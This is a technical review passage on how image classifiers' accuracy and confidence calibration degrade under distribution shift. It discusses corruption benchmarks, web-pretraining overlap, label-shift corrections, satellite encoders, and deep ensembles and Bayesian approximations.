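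REOBench and EarthShift, two benchmarks for satellite and aerial imaging, cover dozens of shifts, but Lehmann and colleagues found that both report only accuracy. They also reviewed 152 papers on models pretrained for Earth observation, and none reported ECE, Brier score or a plot of confidence against accuracy. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to adjusting the sensor. In their own tests on simulated cloud, noise and blur, the ranking of models on clean images poorly predicted their ranking by the third severity level.

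### Whether corruptions predict natural shifts

Software can corrupt a million photographs overnight, while collecting images from a new hospital takes months. Testing on corrupted photographs would save a lot of work if the results predicted how well a model performs on the new hospital's images.

Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet models. They didn't compare raw accuracies, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on shifted ones as well. Instead they measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model f achieves beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

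$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 68.6% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 80% on ImageNet. If the model gets 70% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

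Hendrycks and colleagues argued that some natural shifts resemble corruptions more than ImageNet-V2 does. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 ImageNet classes and found that performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on these photographs. Data augmentation also improved performance on ImageNet-R, but it did little for performance on images of shop fronts in France. Synthetic corruptions thus seem to be a fair substitute for natural shifts in texture and fine detail, but a poor one for changes in what the pictures contain.

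Agnihotri and colleagues compared how models that label every pixel of a street scene perform on synthetic corruptions and in actual bad weather. The overall correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did. These correlations use raw performance, so part of the 0.76 probably reflects some models being better at everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

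These correlations all concern how well models classify, so they don't show whether a model with a low ECE on ImageNet-C will also have a low ECE at a new hospital. Anyone who needs trustworthy confidence scores there should test them on labelled images from that hospital.

### Errors that come from the labels

Some of a model's measured errors are due to wrong labels in the test set. ImageNet-ReaL relabels the ImageNet test photographs, correcting many labels and allowing several per picture, since a photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse. Wrong labels also distort measurements of calibration. If 5% of labels were wrong, a model that was right about every picture at 99% confidence would score about 95% and appear overconfident by about 4 percentage points.

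How much label errors affect a measured shift depends on how the benchmark was made. ImageNet-C copies its labels from the clean photographs, so both sets contain the same errors, which therefore can't explain much of the drop in accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, which suggests that worse labels are not the reason models do worse. They also note that a critic questioned ObjectNet's labels, though the same critic still found a substantial drop after allowing for the label problems.

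ImageNet-A is more exposed to label errors because it was filtered to keep photographs that a network got wrong, and a correct prediction on a mislabelled photograph counts as wrong. Filtering therefore raises the share of bad labels, which then have to be removed by hand. The roughly 10% of images that people got wrong could include both remaining bad labels and pictures that are hard to recognise.

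### Models that have already seen the web

The cartoons and paintings in ImageNet-R are a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They are much less clearly a shift for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures to captions from hundreds of millions of web pages, because the web contains many such images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated how many renditions are in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of them, and ran the classifiers on 200 million LAION images. At least 7.9% of these, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test pictures from LAION and found that CLIP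 still did well, but about 11 million other renditions had remained in the data.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The model trained only on natural images classified 17.8% of renditions correctly. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised that to 40.8%, while accuracy on natural images barely changed (39.7% against 39.0%). Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings and paintings therefore came from having trained on drawings and paintings. At least 5% of the test images in ImageNet-R and in several DomainNet styles belonged to the opposite category. The natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions before the team removed those images.

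The same problem affects ImageNet-C, since Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION. They built LAION-C from six distortions that the web should rarely contain, such as cutting a photograph into bent vertical lines or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other photographs. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad classes and took 273 photographs of each, which gives about 131,000 images across the six distortions and five severities. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

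LAION-C also separates strong models, which ImageNet-C no longer does. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the scores of recent models had levelled off. Across nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on older shift benchmarks. The best of the models tested in 2025, a large network called EVA, scored 67.5% on LAION-C and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, although the two are less than nine points apart on ordinary ImageNet. Further training on the distortions raised one model from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines, so the pictures still contain enough information to classify.

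Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. One of these covers the photograph with small patches of other pictures, which at full strength hide about 92% of the object. The models may be relying on what remains of the background, which would fail if the background changed too. Distortions strange enough to be missing from the web will also never occur in a hospital or on the road, so LAION-C tests generalisation better than it tests readiness for any particular job.

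An image can be shifted relative to the calibration data even if the model saw similar images in pretraining. Engineers often fine-tune a web-pretrained model on a narrower set of photographs and calibrate its confidence on those photographs. A cartoon then differs from the calibration images, even if the model saw thousands of cartoons in pretraining. Studies should therefore report the pretraining, fine-tuning, and calibration data separately.

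### Shared toolkits

Two studies can get different results on the same test set because they trained their baselines differently or computed ECE with different bins. Software toolkits reduce these differences. Uncertainty Baselines, a Google project, provides complete training and evaluation scripts for common methods, so that new methods can be compared with properly tuned baselines. Torch-Uncertainty collects methods and metrics for PyTorch.

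Hofman and colleagues designed probly to work across frameworks, including PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax. It has four steps that users can combine. It first converts an ordinary model into one that expresses uncertainty, for example by duplicating it into an ensemble. It then stores the predictions in a common format, turns them into a score or a decision such as deferring, and evaluates the result for a chosen task. In the accompanying benchmark, every method on ImageNet starts from the same ResNet-50 design, and the scores are averages over three runs.

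Methods compared in a shared toolkit aren't necessarily tested under shift. The probly comparison of selective prediction uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its other ImageNet test concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The OpenOOD benchmark also focuses on OOD inputs. FD-Shifts measures how well confidence detects errors across several kinds of shift. Researchers who want to know how a method behaves on images from a new scanner still have to add those images themselves.

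## Why good calibration on familiar images does not carry over to shifted ones

Suppose a car's image classifier gives every picture a confidence of 0.8, by day and by night. It is right on 90% of day images and 50% of night images. Its engineers test it on a mix of 75% day and 25% night images, where its accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

On this mix, confidence equals accuracy, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the same model is 30 percentage points overconfident on the night images alone and 10 points underconfident on the day images alone.

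### Errors that cancel until the mix changes

Calibration is averaged over a distribution, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, but they stop cancelling when the mix of images changes. For example, a model that is 10 points underconfident on daytime images and 30 points overconfident on night images would appear calibrated overall only if 25% of the images were taken at night. In winter, with half the driving after dark, it would be 10 points overconfident overall.

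More testing on the original mix would not reveal the problem, because even a million test images would give an ECE of zero. Temperature scaling would not help either, because the model would already be calibrated on the held-out images used to fit it.

A model that gave 0.9 by day and 0.5 by night would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. To see what this requires in general, write A for the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if wrong), f(x) for the confidence, and w(x) for how many times as common an image is in use as in the test data. Under covariate shift, the average error in use is a weighted average over the test data:

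$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[A - f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[w(x)\,(A - f(x))]$$

Ordinary calibration ensures only that the unweighted errors average to zero at each confidence level. In the shift to night driving, w is 4 for night images and 0 for day images, so the weighted errors average 0.25 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3.

Multicalibration is a stricter condition that requires the errors to average to zero for each subgroup or weight in a family. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes an earlier proof that if this family includes w, the model stays calibrated on the shifted images. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a related guarantee that depends on how closely the family can approximate w.

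Both results require test data with at least a few images from the new conditions. If the engineers have no night images, w is infinite at night and the formula cannot be used. A new scanner can cause the same problem, because the old scanner may never have produced similar images. The model's confidence on such images then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and no measurement on familiar images can bound the error.

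### When the disease rate changes

A model that gave the right probability for every image would avoid the day-and-night problem, but it could still be wrong under label shift, which changes the right probabilities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows on simulated data that even the best possible classifier, with exact probabilities for the original population, needs a correction for the new one.

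Take a screening model that gives a scan a score of 0.5 at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and suppose the score is correct there. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

1. Before the scan, the patient's odds were 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the scan multiplied the odds by 9.
2. At a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99.
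3. The same scan again multiplies the odds by 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.
4. Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

With s for the old score, s′ for the new one, and π and π′ for the old and new disease rates, the rule is

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

At the second clinic, about 83 of 1,000 patients with a score of 0.5 have the disease, although the uncorrected score implies 500. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula, which assumes pure label shift and that the original score is a meaningful probability.

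Temperature scaling cannot correct for the new disease rate. In a two-class model, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, but this correction requires subtracting a constant (here ln 11, or about 2.4). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature.

In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, against 52.2% of the test cases. Temperature scaling improved ECE on the development cases, but the test cases needed a separate correction for class frequency, which lowered ECE overall and for malignant cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error grew with the change in prevalence across 30 medical image tasks. A correction that rescaled and offset the logits, weighted by the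 new class frequencies, removed most of the error that remained after temperature scaling.

### The 2019 test on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer network on clean ImageNet images, then tested them under 80 corruption settings.

The comparison covered the plain network, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, dropout, and variational inference. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the predictions from many runs. Variational inference learns a distribution over each weight, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the last layer. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted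 test sets, so a quarter of the settings had worse calibration than the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
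| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error throughout, but by a smaller percentage where the plain network was worst calibrated. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of the error by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. On ImageNet it cut them by 46% and 21%.

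The ranking of the methods also changed with the severity of the shift, so a method chosen on mildly corrupted photographs would have been the wrong one for severe corruption. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031), but at the upper quartile its ECE was much higher (0.180 against 0.110). On ImageNet, dropout was the best method at the lower quartile, but at the upper quartile its ECE was twice the ensemble's.

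Recalibrating on familiar data can also worsen calibration on shifted data. In the same study's test on advertising data, with some inputs scrambled to simulate shift, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

The image experiments used one basic network design per dataset. Doubling the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy shift, but the study did not show whether a different kind of network would do better.

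### Whether newer networks closed the gap

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined 180 models from 16 families. The best calibrated included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters of older image networks. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as images became more corrupted. Across families, the models best calibrated on familiar images tended to remain the best calibrated on shifted ones.

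That last finding seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, but they mostly varied the uncertainty method while keeping the network design fixed, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied the network. A good network family can remain better calibrated than others even when a correction fitted to any one of its members stops working. A model can also keep its place in the ranking while its ECE gets much worse.

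Later comparisons found that calibration carried over less. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared several measures on familiar and shifted images, and calibration had the weakest correlation between the two. For every measure, results on a separate set of shifted images were the best predictor. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), accuracy and robustness to corruption both correlated strongly with ECE among the 1,000 most accurate networks. Most of these correlations disappeared when the comparison included the top 4,000, so a pattern among leading models may not hold for weaker ones.

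By 2025, some newer networks were underconfident on familiar images. Hekler and colleagues tested three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, along with three older networks, on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

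Because of this cancellation, correcting a model on clean images can worsen its calibration on shifted ones. Suppose a shift raises a model's confidence by 12 points relative to its accuracy. A model that starts 9 points underconfident ends up 3 points overconfident. If engineers first remove the 9 points using clean photographs, it ends up about 12 points overconfident. This happened with EVA under heavy corruption, where temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models partly to find out which corrections avoid such reversals.

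The improvement also did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on 10,015 skin-lesion images and then corrupted the test images. ECE again rose along with the error rate, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The choice of network still mattered, since ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under shift. But they attribute the unusual ImageNet pattern mainly to pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, and hospitals rarely have an equivalent supply of scans.

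### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on satellite and aerial pictures. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial pictures and seven on ordinary photographs, while the last used random filters as a baseline. The team froze each encoder, trained a final linear layer on its features, and tested the result on four classification datasets. They simulated sensor noise, motion blur, and cloud with shadow, each at five severities. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at severity 5.

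On clean images, the two groups of trained encoders had nearly equal calibration, with an average ECE of 0.034 for the satellite group and 0.038 for the photograph group. At cloud severity 3, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and average ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite group and 0.24 for the photograph group. The table shows five of the encoders, the first three from the satellite group.

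| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 | ECE, noise severity 3 | ECE, blur severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticon | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Clay | 84.9% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| TerraMind | 86.9% | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Swin-Tiny | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of the 16 encoders on clean images and the lowest at cloud severity 3. Temperature scaling raised its ECE at that severity by 0.069, which is consistent with a model that starts out underconfident, like those Hekler and colleagues studied.

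Lehmann and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. τ was 0.07 between the rankings by clean ECE and by ECE at cloud severity 3. Sixteen encoders make 120 pairs, so about 64 pairs kept their order and 56 swapped, which is barely better than a random ordering would do. The accuracy ranking was more stable, with a τ of 0.39. ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed well (0.72), so a test on moderately cloudy images predicts the ECE ranking on very cloudy ones much better than a test on clear images does.

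Some of the disorder is probably measurement noise. The clean ECEs ranged from 0.020 to 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily reorder encoders with similar scores. With only 16 encoders, any single τ is also imprecise. The trend across severities is better evidence: agreement with the clean ranking fell as severity increased under all three corruptions. When the encoders labelled every pixel instead of the whole image, the calibration ranking also broke down under sensor noise, though so did the accuracy ranking.

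### Features that barely move

The satellite encoders were overconfident, and their average ECE was higher than that of the photograph encoders in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The extra spectral bands given to some encoders did not cause the difference. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, ECE at cloud severity 3 was still 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group.

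Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite encoders are too rigid. The final layer computes confidence from the features, so confidence hardly changes when corruption hardly moves the features, even if they no longer separate the classes. The team measured how well the arrangement of a dataset's features was preserved under corruption, with 1 meaning no change. The satellite group averaged about 0.82 and the photograph group about 0.61. Confidence also fell less in the satellite group as an image's features moved further from their clean position.

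Encoders with more rigid features tended to show a larger rise in ECE in all 15 conditions, but the median correlation was 0.39 and only six of the correlations were statistically significant. Panopticon was an exception, with rigid features (0.79) but the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in network design, size and training recipe. Encoders for ordinary photographs often train on blurred and recoloured copies, which may have prepared them for these corruptions. Showing that rigidity causes overconfidence would require encoders that differ only in their training images.

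### Three remedies and abstention

None of the three remedies that Lehmann and colleagues tried restored calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, changed the satellite group's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 at cloud severity 3. Ensembles of five final layers helped some encoders, but unevenly. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These ensembles are a weaker test than the one by Ovadia and colleagues, because all five members read the same frozen features. If cloud barely changes those features, the five final layers have little basis for making different predictions.

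The third remedy replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of a single function. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. That might be a good trade for a satellite service only if most of its images are cloudy.

On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest, but this benefit also shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. Part of this decline is arithmetic. At 34% accuracy, abstaining on 10% of predictions would raise accuracy to only 38% even if all of them were wrong (0.34/0.9 = 0.378).

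The ranking also got worse. The excess area under the risk curve rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Judging by the average accuracies, these values are about a quarter and about half of the value for random confidence, so confidence still held some information about errors, but much less. Averaged over the corruptions, 14% of test images in the satellite group and 6% in the photograph group had strongly displaced features, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong prediction. A system that answers whenever confidence exceeds 0.9 would answer on all of these images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing deferral on changes in the features instead, but they did not test this.

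Simulated cloud only approximates real cloud, and fine-tuning the whole encoder might change the results. But calibration also worsens on real images from new places. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* tested models developed on one mammography dataset against datasets from other countries. One model's ECE reached 0.40 and another's 0.45. A temperature fitted on the original data lowered ECE on every new dataset, but the largest drop was only from 0.40 to 0.35. The new datasets differed in patients as well as equipment, so an unknown part of the remaining error may come from a different proportion of cancer cases, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

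## Averaging over several models: ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Two copies of a network trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights usually agree about ordinary test photographs and disagree more often about unusual ones. The training data gives no reason to prefer either copy, so engineers can average their probabilities. If one copy assigns a foggy picture 95% dog and 5% wolf, and the other assigns it 25% dog and 75% wolf, the average is 60% dog and 40% wolf, which is less confident than either copy's prediction alone.

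The Bayesian form of this idea averages over every possible setting θ of the weights, counting each one according to how plausible it is given the training data D:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

The posterior, p(θ|D), is high for weights that explain the training labels well and seemed plausible beforehand. Nobody can compute the integral for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average over a small number M of weight settings, as on the right. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) describes the posterior as having many separate peaks, a lot of which give essentially the same predictions, so a small sample may be enough.

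### Five ways to obtain the networks

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, train it on the whole training set in a different random order, and average the networks' predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks. Training each network on a random resample of the data, as is often done with ensembles of decision trees, made the networks worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. On ImageNet, five networks reduced the error rate from a single network's 22.2% to 19.1%, and ten reduced it to 18.7%.

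Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and average the predictions.

Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight. Each training step draws weights from these distributions, measures the loss, and adjusts the means and spreads. A penalty for differing from the prior keeps the spreads from shrinking to zero. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights and averages the network's outputs.

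The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the training loss rises around its weights. The more a small change to a weight raises the loss, the narrower the distribution assigned to that weight. The full calculation involves every pair of weights, so engineers often apply it only to the last layer.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves a network's weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. It then averages the predictions of networks sampled from that distribution.

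| Method | Training | Storage | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M networks | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One network | One per sample |
| Variational inference | One run, with noisier steps | Two numbers per weight | One per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run, then a curvature calculation | One network and the last layer's spreads | One, plus cheap last-layer samples |
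| SWAG | One run, with weights saved along the way | Average weights and their main variations | One per sample |

Dropout, variational inference, Laplace and SWAG usually explore the area around a single peak of the posterior, while a deep ensemble takes one point from each of several peaks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) compared these methods with a very slow one that samples from the posterior itself. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, SWAG and dropout came closer to the slow method's predictions than the deep ensemble did. But on image classification tasks with natural shifts, ensembles were generally more accurate and better calibrated than the single-peak methods. How closely a method matches the exact Bayesian answer therefore seems a poor guide to its usefulness, although critics have questioned how well the slow method's samples represent the posterior.

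Engineers can also combine the two approaches by building an ensemble of Bayesian networks. Seligmann and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and calibration only slightly over a plain ensemble. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that once ensembles were large enough, plain ones did consistently better than Bayesian ones on familiar data. The Bayesian ones did better on out-of-distribution measures.

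### Splitting the entropy

For M networks with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the epistemic part of the entropy H, which is what remains after subtracting the aleatoric part, equals the members' average divergence from p̄:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})}_{\text{disagreement (epistemic)}}$$

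The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a member's prediction is from the ensemble's average prediction. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of one bit.

When ten networks classify an image as A or B and their average prediction is 50/50, the total uncertainty is one bit. If every network gives 50/50, all of it is aleatoric. If five are certain of A and five are certain of B, all of it is epistemic. If five give 90/10 and five give 10/90, 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 bits are epistemic.

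Engineers use the epistemic part to choose which images to label next and to detect OOD inputs, but it often carries the same information as the aleatoric part. *Position* reports that the two were almost perfectly correlated for a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet. In related tests, the epistemic score predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as the aleatoric score did. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a case where the epistemic score's correlation with aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. It also notes that a high correlation can be legitimate, since the ambiguous images in a dataset may also be the ones the model has learned least about.

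Other objections concern the formula itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that the epistemic term does not peak under complete ignorance, and a study in which existing estimators became nearly useless when the data contained real ambiguity. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the term's drawbacks but still uses it because it has worked well for choosing training data and detecting errors and OOD inputs.

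Some of the mixing of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty follows from arithmetic. With five networks and two classes, the total uncertainty is zero if all five are certain of the same class, and 0.72 bits if one of them is certain of the other class. Any total in between requires at least one unsure network, whose own entropy counts as aleatoric. For example, a total of 0.14 bits must include at least 0.09 aleatoric bits. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove such a limit for two classes in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, and their simulations support it for more classes. The limit affects predictions whose aleatoric part is below 1/M bits, where M is the number of networks. When the networks are confident, most images fall in this range.

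Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles with some classes held out as OOD inputs. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric score often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic score did. Adding members raised the epistemic share. A fixed threshold on the epistemic score can therefore stop working when engineers switch to a larger network, even with the same training images.

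### When members disagree and when they fail together

Training pushes all ensemble members towards the same answers on the training images but constrains their answers much less on images unlike those, so members tend to disagree more on shifted images. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirmed this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested whether disagreement added anything to the members' own uncertainty. They found that members disagreed by nearly the same amount on familiar and shifted photographs when they were, on average, equally unsure about them.

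In those tests, then, disagreement rose under shift only because more of the images were hard for each network individually. Measuring it would have given little extra warning to an engineer already monitoring a single network's uncertainty. The shifted test sets all contained known classes, so this result doesn't conflict with Hofman and colleagues' finding that ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting OOD inputs.

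Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested an ensemble trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, agreement was highest on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The training set contained no letters, so none of the networks had learned to tell the two apart. Similarly, if every tumour image in a training set came from one scanner, all the members could learn to recognize the scanner, whatever their starting weights.

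Combining different types of network doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) combined six models that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. A majority vote got about 73 of 1,600 test images wrong, and all six models had misclassified 52 of those. No combination was significantly more accurate than the best single model, though a simple average gave the best calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019. Some of the 52 images may be mislabelled, but agreement between the models would not reveal whether the labels or the predictions were wrong.

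He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, suggest one reason for such failures. Ensembles of different network designs address uncertainty about which design to use, but estimating uncertainty from a change in the data requires features that reflect how far an image is from the training set.

### Whether averaging improves calibration

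Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles give well-calibrated probabilities, but their ImageNet evidence was the log-likelihood and the Brier score, which also improve when accuracy does. Rahaman and Thiery showed that calibration can get worse while these scores improve. An ensemble's top probability is never higher than the average of its members' top probabilities, so averaging cannot raise mean confidence. Accuracy usually rises, and the two effects together push the ensemble towards underconfidence.

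For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery express this with a score, DC, that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. If K members have equal weight and p_i is member i's probability for the first class, then

$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - p_j)^2\big]$$

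The last term is positive unless all the members are identical. An ensemble of perfectly calibrated members is therefore underconfident, and more so the more they disagree. Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100 show the effect:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members as trained | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Members after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
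| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |

Averaging improved calibration when the members were overconfident but made it much worse when they were already calibrated. The calibrated members had 70.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.021, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%. Averaging their predictions could not raise confidence above that level, but it raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the ensemble was necessarily underconfident. The ensemble still had a better log-likelihood than its members, so whether averaging helped depends on which score is used.

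Shift usually makes networks overconfident, and averaging their predictions then brings confidence closer to accuracy. This would explain why Ovadia and colleagues found ensembles well calibrated on corrupted photographs. The benefit disappears if the members remain underconfident after the shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On noisy test images, ECE was 0.066 for the members and 0.151 for the ensemble. They found the same effect on clean images for SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout.

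Seligmann and colleagues' results on natural shifts fit this account. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single models, but tended to be underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the last-layer Laplace model was the best calibrated of the single-peak methods, and the ensemble of Laplace models was the most underconfident ensemble.

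Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single networks. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had almost the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on newly collected photographs of the same classes (0.210). The two approaches also tended to improve predictions on the same images. Across many models, ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks that performed equally well on unshifted data. These results are compatible with the claim that ensembles improve on their own members. Abe and colleagues also note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

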